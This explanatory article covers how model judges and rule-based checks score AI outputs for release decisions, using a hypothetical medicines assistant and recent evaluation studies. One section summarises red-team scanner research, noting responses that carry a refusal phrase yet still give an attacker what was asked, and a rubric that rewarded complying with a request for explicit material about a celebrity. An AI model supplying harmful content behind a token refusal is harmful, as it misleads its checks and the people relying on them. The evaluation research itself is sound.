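# Automated rubric scoring of AI outputs as evidence for governance decisions

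## What is a rubric-based evaluator, and what decisions hang on its score?

A rubric-based evaluator is an automated procedure that scores the output of a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) against a written list of criteria. Organisations use these evaluators to score outputs such as answers to customers, summaries of medical letters and search results. A high score may lead them to send an answer straight to the user or clear a new version of a product for launch, while a low score may lead to a rewrite, a refusal or referral to a member of staff. Often no person reads the answer before the decision takes effect, so the quality of the decision depends on the accuracy of the score.

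A rubric is a written list of items with a rule for scoring each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an implicit judgement of quality into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. The paper's definition for language models requires criteria in ordinary language, an explicit structure that relates them, a division into independent units, and a way to check each unit separately and repeat the check.

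### A medicines assistant and its five criteria

In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers the public's questions about medicines. A user asks whether she can take a painkiller, Medicine A, every day for a week. Its leaflet sets a maximum of six tablets a day and warns people with kidney disease not to take it. The assistant drafts an answer, and an evaluator scores the draft on five criteria, one point each, before the user sees it.

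| Criterion | What earns the point | Likely way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | The draft deals with what the user asked, about the right medicine | Model judge |
| States the maximum daily dose | The figure appears and matches the leaflet | Rule-based check, or a model judge where wording varies |
| Includes every required warning | The kidney warning appears and is correct | Model judge |
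| Contradicts nothing in the leaflet | No statement conflicts with the leaflet | Model judge |
| Links to the leaflet | A working link appears | Rule-based check |

The score is the share of points that the draft earns, so a draft that lacks only the warning scores 0.8.

The term "evaluator" covers both model judges and rule-based checks. A model judge, also called an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a second language model that an organisation has prompted or trained to apply the rubric. A rule-based check, sometimes called a heuristic judge, is a fixed program, such as a keyword match or a format test, that uses no model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model judges can handle free-form text, but their verdicts can vary between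 runs and need calibration against human graders.

Chen and colleagues would call the five criteria atomic, since each is a yes-or-no proposition. A coarser "analytic" rubric grades qualities such as accuracy or clarity on a scale, and a "holistic" one gives a single overall mark. An operator who has to act on the score needs the five separate verdicts to see that the kidney warning is what's missing, because an overall mark of 0.8 doesn't show which criterion failed.

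### Why organisations automated the scoring

Before model judges existed, developers of translation and summarisation software scored text automatically with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Shared words are a poor guide to meaning. If the reference reads "Do not take this medicine if you have kidney disease", the sentence "Do take this medicine if you have kidney disease" scores very well, while "It is unsafe for anyone whose kidneys work poorly" scores close to zero.

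Human reviewers read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive, and medical text requires experts. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated 888 chatbot answers, but only one physician rated each, which the study acknowledges as a limitation. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Polanski, 2025) sets out the protocol for two hospital trials in Dresden in which a language model rewrites medical letters in plain German. Before a patient receives a summary, a member of the study team checks it against a 12-item checklist, which is itself a rubric applied by a person. A second reviewer checks one summary in ten. This is feasible for the 300 or so patients due to receive a summary, but a public assistant that answers thousands of questions a day could not have a pharmacist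 check each answer before sending it.

Chen and colleagues place the shift from overall impressions to explicit criteria in the period up to 2023, when models such as GPT-4 became capable of applying written criteria and projects such as G-Eval and MT-Bench supplied them. Medicine followed a little later. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a research review, found that the number of studies rose sharply in 2025 and early 2026, with patient-facing interactions the most common subject. There is little dispute that model judges save time and annotation costs. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they can match skilled clinicians in judging the completeness of a medical answer, which includes noticing a missing kidney warning.

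### Decisions about an answer and decisions about a version

Suppose the evaluator finds no kidney warning in the draft. The assistant's operator can still release the answer if the rules allow a score of 0.8. It can refine the draft by sending it back for revision, usually with the evaluator's criticism. It can fall back on a safer response, such as a fixed message that refers the user to a pharmacist. Or it can escalate the draft to a stronger evaluator or a person.

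Published systems differ considerably in what they check and how they use the result. In *RubRIX* (2026), a small OpenAI model answers 29 yes-or-no questions about risks in an AI reply to a caregiver, extracts the text behind each risk it flags, and writes three recommendations for refining the reply. The prompts in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that report patient records to clinicians, describe a checker that looks for invented values, contradictions of the record, dangerous recommendations and failure to answer the question. The system discards a failing answer and generates another, up to three times. The checker's prompt also includes an instruction to be lenient because minor omissions are acceptable. In the medicines assistant, that instruction could determine whether a draft without the kidney warning reaches the user.

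When the team changes the assistant's underlying model, its prompt or the documents it draws on, it has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. The team runs the new version on a set of test questions, scores all the answers and then promotes the version, holds it for review or blocks it. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe their consultancy's tool for making this decision about systems that answer from a client's documents. The tool adds a "not evaluable" category for cases where evidence is missing, and a version cannot be promoted on missing evidence. The tool also blocks the whole version if even one answer is blocked.

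*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose builds had to complete at least 80% of their test tasks, pass at least 95% of their safety tests, and meet thresholds for speed, use of context and citation of sources. A build that met all five thresholds went forward, one that narrowly missed went to the engineers, and one that fell far short on any measure was rejected. Over 38 runs, the gate flagged two builds for rejection. *SAGE* (2026) describes a job-search system whose engineers use a model judge's relevance scores to choose between variants in live experiments. They also monitor those scores after launch to catch declines that user engagement does not immediately show.

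Decisions about single answers and decisions about versions need different evidence. To decide whether to release an answer, a reviewer needs to know whether that answer is bad. The decision to promote a version depends on how often its answers are bad, so the evaluator can misjudge many single answers as long as the overall rate is right. For example, Maiorano's safety threshold allows a build to go forward even if it fails one safety test in twenty. People can defend or attack that as a limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to release a particular draft.

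### The four outcomes of a verdict

An evaluator can pass or fail an answer, and the answer can be acceptable or not, which gives four possible outcomes. An answer's "true" status here is what competent people would decide after a proper check. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat that status as settled, assuming that the reviewers agree or have a procedure for resolving their differences. In practice, pharmacists may disagree and have no such procedure.

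Suppose that release depends only on the warning criterion, and that 900 of 1,000 drafts include every required warning and the other 100 lack at least one. The error rates below are illustrative figures from Lee and colleagues.

| | Acceptable: warning present (900) | Unacceptable: warning missing (100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator passes (840)** | 810 correct passes | 30 false passes |
| **Evaluator fails (160)** | 90 false fails | 70 correct fails |

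A false pass is an unacceptable output that the evaluator passes, and a false fail is an acceptable output that it fails. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the evaluator passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Lee and colleagues likewise treat "correct" as the positive class. Papers on harm detection often treat "harmful" as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

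A flawed rubric can produce false passes even when the judge is careful. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two such flaws. The rubric may lack an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or it may include a criterion so vague that a wrong answer satisfies it. For example, if the third criterion in the medicines rubric read only "mentions a warning", a draft that warned of drowsiness but omitted kidney disease would earn the point.

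The operator releases the 840 drafts that pass, and 30 of them, or 3.6%, lack the warning. That percentage depends on how many drafts lacked the warning to begin with, as well as on the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. If a worse assistant left out the warning in 400 of 1,000 drafts, the same evaluator would pass 660, of which 120, or 18%, would lack the warning.

The table also shows that a team can correct for the evaluator's errors when estimating the overall share of acceptable drafts, but not when deciding what to do with a single draft. In the original case, the pass rate is 84% although 90% of the drafts are acceptable. A team that knows the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the 90% from the 84%, and Lee and colleagues provide the correction and its margin of error. But no correction can identify the 30 bad answers among the 840 drafts that pass. Of the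 160 drafts that fail, 90 are acceptable, so an operator who replaces every failed draft with a refusal withholds a good answer from more than half of the users affected. This is a reason to send at least some of those drafts to a person instead.

False fails can also distort decisions about versions. Suppose one blocked answer blocks the whole version, and a blocking check wrongly fails one acceptable answer in a thousand. If the check's errors are independent, a sound version that gives 200 acceptable answers on the test set has an 18% chance of being blocked.

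### From a score to a claim

Assurance evidence is a recorded result used to justify a stated claim about a system to someone who must rely on that claim, such as a regulator, a hospital considering buying the assistant, or the executive who signs the release. The evidence can justify the claim only when combined with reasoning that links the two. Safety engineers call the claim, evidence and reasoning together an assurance case.

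A mean score of 0.92 is hard to interpret as evidence without a specific claim to test, because very different results can produce the same mean. Suppose the medicines assistant gave 1,000 answers, each scored on five one-point criteria, and they earned 4,600 of the 5,000 points. The 400 lost points might all be for the link to the leaflet, with every answer carrying its warnings, or all for missing warnings, in which case 40% of the answers lacked one and still scored 0.8 each. The mean also doesn't account for the evaluator's own mistakes.

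The claim "fewer than 2% of released answers omit a required warning" specifies a group of answers, a fault and a limit, so a pharmacist with a good sample could prove it wrong. The evaluator in the table does not meet that limit, since 3.6% of the answers it releases lack the warning. To meet it with the same drafts and the same sensitivity, the evaluator would have to catch at least 84 of the 100 bad drafts instead of 70. Zeloni and colleagues come closer to making claims of this form, because their tool reports the proportion of answers in each test run that passed the criterion on support from the source documents, instead of an average of judge scores. But that proportion is still based on the evaluator's verdicts, and it can't support a claim about the answers themselves until somebody has measured the evaluator's errors.

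Suppose pharmacists read a random sample of released answers and find a required warning missing in 1% of them. Supporting the claim of "fewer than 2%" requires showing that the sample was large enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, that the pharmacists used the right list of warnings, and that nobody has since changed the judge configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompt, rubric, settings and threshold that produce the score. The same sample can't provide an estimate of the evaluator's specificity, because it contains no drafts that the evaluator failed. Estimating specificity requires a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs, including some the evaluator failed, that both people and the evaluator have labelled.

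The reasoning must also justify applying the result from the tested answers to the answers users will get. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. He was speaking of AI models in general, but the medicines assistant has the same problem on a small scale. Its test questions may come from pharmacists who spell the drug's name correctly and mention the kidney disease. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* acknowledges that real patients may word their questions differently from the ones it tested or supply different context, and a patient who does not know that her kidney disease matters will not mention it.

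## How does a model judge turn a rubric into a score?

A model judge reads a rubric and replies in text, so an organisation needs a procedure to turn those replies into a number. The procedure covers every step from wording the criteria to combining the verdicts into a score, and a choice at any step can change which answers reach users. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents free software that turns most of these choices into explicit settings.

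### Criteria and scales

Somebody first has to write the criteria. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, ask that each criterion state clearly what counts as a pass, test only one requirement, and make sense without the other criteria or any outside document. In the medicines assistant's rubric, "Includes every required warning" depends on an outside document, because the judge needs the leaflet to know which warnings are required. "Tells people with kidney disease not to take Medicine A" can be judged without the leaflet, but it applies only to questions about Medicine A.

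Specific criteria of this kind seem to be worth the extra work. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared them with general ones on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. It tested whether several judges would rate a physician's answer above a deliberately poor one. They did so most often with criteria specific to the question. With general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, they often tied the two answers by passing both. The poor answers came from a model that followed criteria for unrelated questions, so they may have been easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

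Each criterion also needs a scale. A binary criterion has two verdicts, met and unmet. An ordinal one has ordered levels, such as a clarity rating from one to five. A nominal one has categories without an order, such as "answers", "refuses" and "refers to a pharmacist". In Autorubric, the rubric's author gives each option a value between 0 and 1, so all three types can contribute to one score.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the three types of criterion on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On the one binary criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four ordinal criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level in only 38% to 58% of cases but came within one level in 85% to 93%. An error of one level hardly moves an average, but it can determine whether an answer passes if the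 operator releases only those rated four or above. On the one nominal criterion, response length, the judge matched the label 81% of the time overall but recognised only 14% of the answers labelled too long. The test had only one binary criterion, and a language model generated the reference labels, so it can't show that binary scales are better in general.

### The prompt and the reply

The judge's prompt must contain the criterion, the permitted verdicts, the answer, and any material the judge needs to check the answer. For the medicines assistant, that material is the user's question and the leaflet. Tkachenko and colleagues give their judge only the answer and one criterion, which works if the criterion contains the necessary facts, as in "States a maximum of six tablets a day".

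Autorubric shuffles the order of the options on multi-option criteria because many judges favour an option for its position in the list. It can also add worked examples with known verdicts, balanced between passes and fails to avoid biasing the judge towards either. In a test on 819 marking decisions about students' chemistry answers, adding five such examples raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 previously correct ones wrong.

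The operator can ask for all the verdicts in one call to the model or make a separate call for each criterion. With a single call, a fluent and friendly draft may get undeserved credit for its dose, an example of what educational researchers call the halo effect. Autorubric makes separate calls to reduce this risk. This requires more calls, so three judges and five criteria need 15 for each draft.

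A program then has to read the reply. Autorubric asks for JSON, a text format with labelled fields, containing a verdict of "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and an explanation of one or two sentences. The explanation helps a reviewer find mistakes, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may compose it after the fact, so it does not reliably show how the model reached its verdict.

### Checklists that stay fixed and quotations that a program can check

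A quotation from the answer is easier to verify than an explanation. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS around this idea, mainly for marking essays and summaries. It works in three stages:

1. A model converts the human rubric into a checklist, with rules about the evidence that each item needs. The conversion can come out differently each time, so the software saves one version and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The judge uses that version for every text.
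2. The software numbers the sentences of the text. The judge rates each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supplies quotations with their sentence numbers. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence cited.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have marked, converts the ratings into a score on the human markers' scale.

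In the medicines assistant, a judge that credits a draft with the kidney warning would have to copy out the sentence that gives it. The check fails if the judge has invented the warning or ignored the draft. But the program checks only that the quoted words appear in the draft, so a judge that misreads "Do take this medicine if you have kidney disease" as a warning can still pass by quoting it accurately. A judge also cannot quote an omission, so a verdict that the warning is missing comes without comparable evidence. For qualities such as tone, which no single sentence can establish, RULERS accepts a general statement with representative passages, and it can flag the items that are hardest to check for human review.

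On a large set of student essays, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.71 with human markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same model scored 0.46 when asked for one overall mark. This comparison favors RULERS, which used 200 human-marked essays to adjust its scores to the human scale. When Hong and colleagues adjusted the simple method's scores in the same way, its agreement rose to 0.54, so the adjustment accounts for about a third of the difference. On summaries, RULERS scored only slightly higher than the adjusted simple method (0.40 against 0.37), and with two of Meta's Llama models as judges, a different checklist method did better than RULERS.

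Removing the quotations lowered agreement on the essays from 0.71 to 0.68, which is within the margin of error. The better reason to require them is that a reviewer can check a quoted sentence in seconds, but has to read the whole answer to check a verdict without a quotation.

### Adding up the verdicts

The usual way to combine verdicts is a weighted average. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *vᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

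score = (*w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *wₙvₙ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

Autorubric uses this formula and also allows negative weights for faults. These reduce the numerator, while the denominator includes only the positive weights. The software keeps the final score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the user of the medicines assistant takes a second drug that interacts dangerously with Medicine A. The operator uses the weights below and releases any draft that scores at least 0.7.

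| Criterion | Weight | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.4 | Met | Met |
| Interaction warning | 0.3 | **Unmet** | Met |
| Source | 0.1 | Met | Unmet |
| Clarity | 0.1 | Met | Unmet |
| Tone | 0.1 | Met | Unmet |
| **Score** | | **0.7** | **0.7** |

Draft 1 is well written but leaves out the interaction. Draft 2 is clumsy, brusque and unsourced, but it gives the user the two facts she needs. Both pass, and any threshold high enough to reject Draft 1 would also reject Draft 2. The weighted average is *compensatory*, meaning that points for some criteria can make up for points lost on others. Here, Draft 1's source, clear wording and pleasant tone made up for its missing safety warning.

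A verdict of "cannot assess" can make this worse. Suppose the second drug's leaflet fails to load, and the judge returns that verdict for the interaction warning. One of Autorubric's settings skips such criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch used it by default in their experiments. The criterion then drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and Draft 1 scores 0.7 / 0.7, or 1.0. If the operator counts the criterion as zero instead, Draft 1 scores 0.7 and still passes. It is safer to refuse approval whenever evidence is missing, as Zeloni and colleagues' tool does.

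### Required criteria

The operator can fix this by making the warning a required criterion. The operator then releases a draft only if it meets both the dose and warning criteria and scores at least 0.7, so Draft 1 fails and Draft 2 passes. An automatic fail, which sets the score to zero when the warning is missing, would also reject Draft 1. In Autorubric's formula, a penalty with a weight of −1 for omitting the warning would do this, because 0.7 − 1 is negative and the software raises negative results to zero.

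When a criterion is required, the judge's mistakes on it can decide whether a draft passes. The judge in the earlier example passed 30 of the 100 drafts that lacked a warning, and a stricter rule for combining verdicts would not have caught any of them. Required criteria also cause more acceptable drafts to fail. If a judge correctly passes 90% of acceptable drafts on each of two required criteria, and its errors are independent, it passes only 81% on both. This strengthens the case for sending failed drafts to a person.

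*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tests rules of this kind, which it calls *non-compensatory*. The first version scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities. If logic or factual support fell below 0.5, the lower of those two scores became the step's score, and the other five qualities could not raise it. This rule made no detectable difference when the score was used as a reward for training a small model.

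Their second version controlled how a pipeline chose among several answers to the same question. The default was the most common answer. The judge's favourite could replace it only if that favourite appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the default did not. If neither appeared, the pipeline could use a newly derived answer that did. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the rule got 17.3% right, against 15.7% when the judge chose freely and 15.3% for the most common answer. On 30 new questions, with the rule unchanged, the judge choosing freely got three right, the most common answer six and the rule eight. The judge had returned neatly formatted preferences for all 30, so a judge's verdict can be wrong even when a program can read its reply.

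These results give the idea only modest support. Neither advantage over the free judge was statistically significant. On the 30 new questions, the rule departed from the default eight times, and four of those times it used a newly derived answer that the free judge could not have chosen. The rule also did slightly better on 500 school mathematics problems, but there it recomputed the answer and did not use the judge's preference. The study did not test rubrics or decisions to release an answer. For the medicines assistant, the two drafts in the table support a required warning more strongly than these experiments do.

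A program should apply mandatory requirements, because a judge that also gives the overall verdict may let an answer's other strengths outweigh a failure to meet them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the rubric required a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five criteria. In another case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer for its better explanation.

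### Several judges

An operator can also put the same criterion to several judges and combine their votes. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of the drafts that contain the warning and 30% of those that lack it, and err independently. If two votes are enough, the panel passes 97% of the good drafts and 22% of the bad ones. If all three must agree, it passes only 3% of the bad drafts, but only 73% of the good ones. A unanimous vote therefore suits a required warning better than a majority vote, provided that someone can review the rejected drafts for good ones.

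In practice the gains are likely to be smaller, because judges often make the same mistakes, particularly when the "panel" is one model asked several times. On the synthetic conversations, repeated votes raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered that of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of three different models scored 57.1%, below the 60.4% Gemini-3-Flash scored alone. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of votes, since GPT-5.4-nano reached 51.0% and the older Llama-3.1-8B only 19.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each arrangement once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to variation between runs. They recommend sending cases with low agreement between judges to a person, which may be a better use of a panel than voting.

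### Rubrics that models write

Writing a separate rubric for each question takes experts a lot of time, so many systems have a model write the criteria too. RubricBench measures how much accuracy is lost this way. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. For each question, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The model judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric.

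| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and some judges do worse because the selected pairs mislead them. All seven judges were more accurate with the human rubric than with their own, by 22 to 28 points, with a median of 27. The gap was not much smaller for the more capable models. More computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 generated rubrics instead of four.

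The gap was widest on safety. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, one system picked the right answer in 25% of the safety pairs when it used its own rubrics and 91% when it used the human ones. On instruction-following questions, the figures were 74% and 86%. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but an example makes the reason for the failures fairly clear. A user asked for explicit material about a real celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated one listed the details the user had requested, so it rewarded the answer that complied.

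People do badly with generated rubrics too. Two experienced annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 54% on the same pairs. The exact figures are uncertain with only two people and 100 pairs, but such a large drop for both the annotators and Gemini suggests that the generated criteria are the main problem.

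Zhang and colleagues compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been sensible additions, but many others concerned side issues or accepted a faulty question as it stood. One user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would yield in savings, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, whereas the generated one checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that had made up a rate of 3%. A similar rubric for the medicines assistant might require a clear yes or no from a draft that should first ask about kidney disease.

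The benchmark contains only hard cases, so the loss on ordinary questions may well be smaller than 27 points. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from deciding whether one answer is good enough. A human rubric doesn't make the judge reliable, since even in the best result in the table, 15% of its choices are wrong.

### What better generation still leaves to experts

More recent work tries to improve the generated rubrics. Rubricon, from the company Handshake AI, has a model draft five rubrics for a question. It collects example answers from a stronger and a weaker model and keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the two. To find gaps in that draft, it writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalize, and checks what is missing from an answer designed to satisfy every criterion. Finally, it removes criteria that the weaker model meets clearly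 more often than the stronger one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics on professional, consumer and health questions. For each question, they ranked eight models' answers once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best competing method reached 0.39. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, since each ranking covers only eight answers, but the generated rubrics do not reproduce the experts' judgements. On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time. That figure leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the table above, and it isn't evidence that the gap has closed.

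Such a rubric may also lack criteria that an operator needs when approving releases. Rubricon is designed to tell good answers from better ones, so when it fills gaps from the unused drafts, it ignores any criterion that every example answer meets. It could therefore leave out the kidney warning criterion if all the example answers included the warning, but the operator needs that criterion to catch the rare draft that omits it. The pruning step also treats the stronger model's answers as better, so it could remove the criterion if that model tended to omit the warning.

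Dhole and Agichtein found that models without help wrote criteria that only loosely resembled the physicians'. Their method, RubricRAG, searches for similar questions that already have expert rubrics and shows those rubrics to the model as examples, 20 of them for HealthBench. With these examples, the models' criteria were closer to the experts' and better at separating good answers from bad. But the method can only work where experts have already written rubrics for comparable questions, which is least likely for a new medicine.

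Expert rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision, and they noticed that the human-written answers in HealthBench scored poorly against the physicians' own criteria. They still recommend that experts always review and improve a generated rubric, which they say takes far less time than writing one from scratch. For the medicines assistant, a model could draft criteria for a new drug from those pharmacists wrote for related drugs. A pharmacist would still have to check the draft against the leaflet, add any missing warnings, and decide which criteria an answer must meet however well it scores on the others.

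## When is a rule-based check enough?

A rule-based check is enough when it tests exactly what the operator needs to know. For example, a program can check "Links to the leaflet" by following the link and confirming that the leaflet opens. "Includes every required warning" is harder to check, because whether an output gives a warning depends on its meaning, and the program compares only characters. For a check like this, the operator needs to know the rates of false passes and false fails.

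### What each kind of check establishes

| Kind of check | Example for the medicines assistant | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required phrase | The draft contains "kidney disease" | The words appear | Whether the draft uses them to warn |
| Forbidden phrase | The draft never contains "safe for everyone" | Those words are absent | Whether it makes the same claim in other words |
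| Format or schema test | The dose field holds a whole number | The format is right | Whether the number is right |
| Source and version match | The cited leaflet has the current version number | The draft cites the current leaflet | Whether the leaflet supports the draft |
| Personal-data detection | No text has the form of a phone number | No data in the listed formats | Names, and details that identify someone |
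| Refusal-phrase match | The draft contains "I can't advise on that" | A stock refusal appears | Whether advice follows it anyway |
| Program distilled from a model judge | A score computed from length, layout and word overlap | The draft has features that the model linked with quality | Whether the draft is correct |

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each must hold. A schema test checks only the format, so a draft with 8 in the dose field passes even though the leaflet's maximum is 6. The operator can catch this error by adding a rule that compares the field with a stored maximum. That rule is enough for the dose if somebody keeps the stored maximum up to date and the sentence shown to the user takes its number from the same field. Free text beside the field could still give a different dose.

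Programs detect personal data best in numbers with a built-in check. The last of the ten digits in a British NHS number is calculated from the other nine, so a program can rule out about ten in eleven random ten-digit numbers. It has no such test for a description like "my neighbour Anna, who is on dialysis".

### A negated warning and a rejected paraphrase

Suppose a rule passes any draft that contains the words "do not take Medicine A if you have kidney disease". One draft reads: "You may have seen the advice 'do not take Medicine A if you have kidney disease', but a week's course is fine." It contains the phrase but contradicts the warning, so the rule produces a false pass. Another reads: "Medicine A can harm people whose kidneys work poorly, so avoid it if that applies to you." A pharmacist would accept this draft, but the rule produces a false fail because the exact phrase is missing.

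Adding accepted wordings to the list reduces false fails but also gives bad drafts more ways to pass. At the extreme, a rule that accepts any mention of kidneys would pass both the good paraphrase and "Medicine A is easy on the kidneys".

The rule returns the same two verdicts every time the operator runs it. This repeatability helps the operator tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or the evaluator, but it doesn't make the rule valid, because both verdicts are wrong. The operator can discover the errors only by comparing the verdicts with a pharmacist's.

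### The same attacks and answers with a different evaluator

Security testing shows how large these errors can become. A vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a language model prompts designed to make it misbehave, then reports an attack success rate. If *xᵢ* is an attack, *yᵢ* is the model's response, and the evaluator *E* returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, then over *N* attempts

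attack success rate = (*E*(*x₁*, *y₁*) + … + *E*(*x_N*, *y_N*)) / *N*

The evaluator is part of how the rate is defined, so changing the evaluator can change the rate even when the model stays the same. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Garak, a widely used open-source scanner in which 82% of the built-in evaluators are rule-based. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, then had both Garak's evaluators and a model judge, Grok-4.1, label the roughly 23,000 responses.

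The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. The disagreement rate is the most that the two evaluators' success rates can differ, and the difference is smaller when disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If two evaluators disagree on 10% of responses, their success rates can differ by zero to ten percentage points.

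Disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, relabel the responses in the 22 unstable categories under more detailed instructions. Garak's evaluators matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. In the "Misleading" category, Garak's evaluator matched only 2% of the labels. On requests for malicious software, Garak matched 21% and Grok-4.1 matched 95%.

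Refusal phrases are one source of such errors. The paper gives an example of a refusal that a keyword rule counts as a successful attack. A response can also contain a refusal phrase and still supply what the attacker wanted, according to the instructions given to GPT-5.2.

The reference labels came from GPT-5.2, which weakens the comparison. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, but the sample had only about eight responses per category. Grok-4.1 may also share some of GPT-5.2's mistakes, which would inflate its 89% match rate. However, shared mistakes are unlikely to explain a match rate of 2%.

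Replacing the rules with a model judge doesn't remove the uncertainty either. According to the paper's abstract, reported success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. That figure comes from comparing Grok-4.1 with GPT-5.2, so it reflects uncertainty that remains even with a model judge. It is a worst case because it assumes all the disagreements push the rate the same way.

In four of the 22 categories, the rules matched the reference labels better than Grok-4.1 did. Two of the four involve antivirus test signatures and terminal control codes. In those two, success means producing a particular string of characters, which a program can recognise exactly.

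The researchers also estimated what it would cost to replace the rules selectively, starting with the categories where the judge helped most. Replacing the first few raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories replaced and fell to 89.3% with all 22, at an extra cost of $5.25. The drop is too small to mean much, particularly since the researchers used the same responses to choose the order and measure the result. Most of the gain came from replacing a handful of bad rules, so it makes sense to test each rule separately before paying for a judge in every category.

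### Programs that a model writes

People write most rules by hand, but a model can write them too. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, present a system called PAJAMA that asks a strong model for scoring programs once, instead of asking it for a verdict on every answer. They tested it on five collections of paired answers, where the task was to pick the answer that people or a strong model had preferred. It works as follows:

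1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short Python programs, each guided by one of ten rubrics, such as relevance or completeness.
2. Each program scores both answers in a pair. The higher score earns its vote, and the program abstains if the two scores are too close.
3. The system tries the programs on up to 500 pairs with known preferences, drops those that do worse than chance, and keeps the best. Between eight and 21 programs survived, depending on the collection.
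4. A statistical model weights the surviving programs' votes by their estimated accuracy and combines them into one verdict.

The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time and processed 439 pairs a second on a desktop CPU. OLMo-2-13B, a mid-sized model judge, reached 79.7% at about nine pairs a second, so the programs were 47 times faster and slightly less accurate. The best judges reached about 88%. The programs did worse on the two collections whose test labels came entirely from people (70% and 72%) than on the two that GPT-4 had labelled (81% and 89%).

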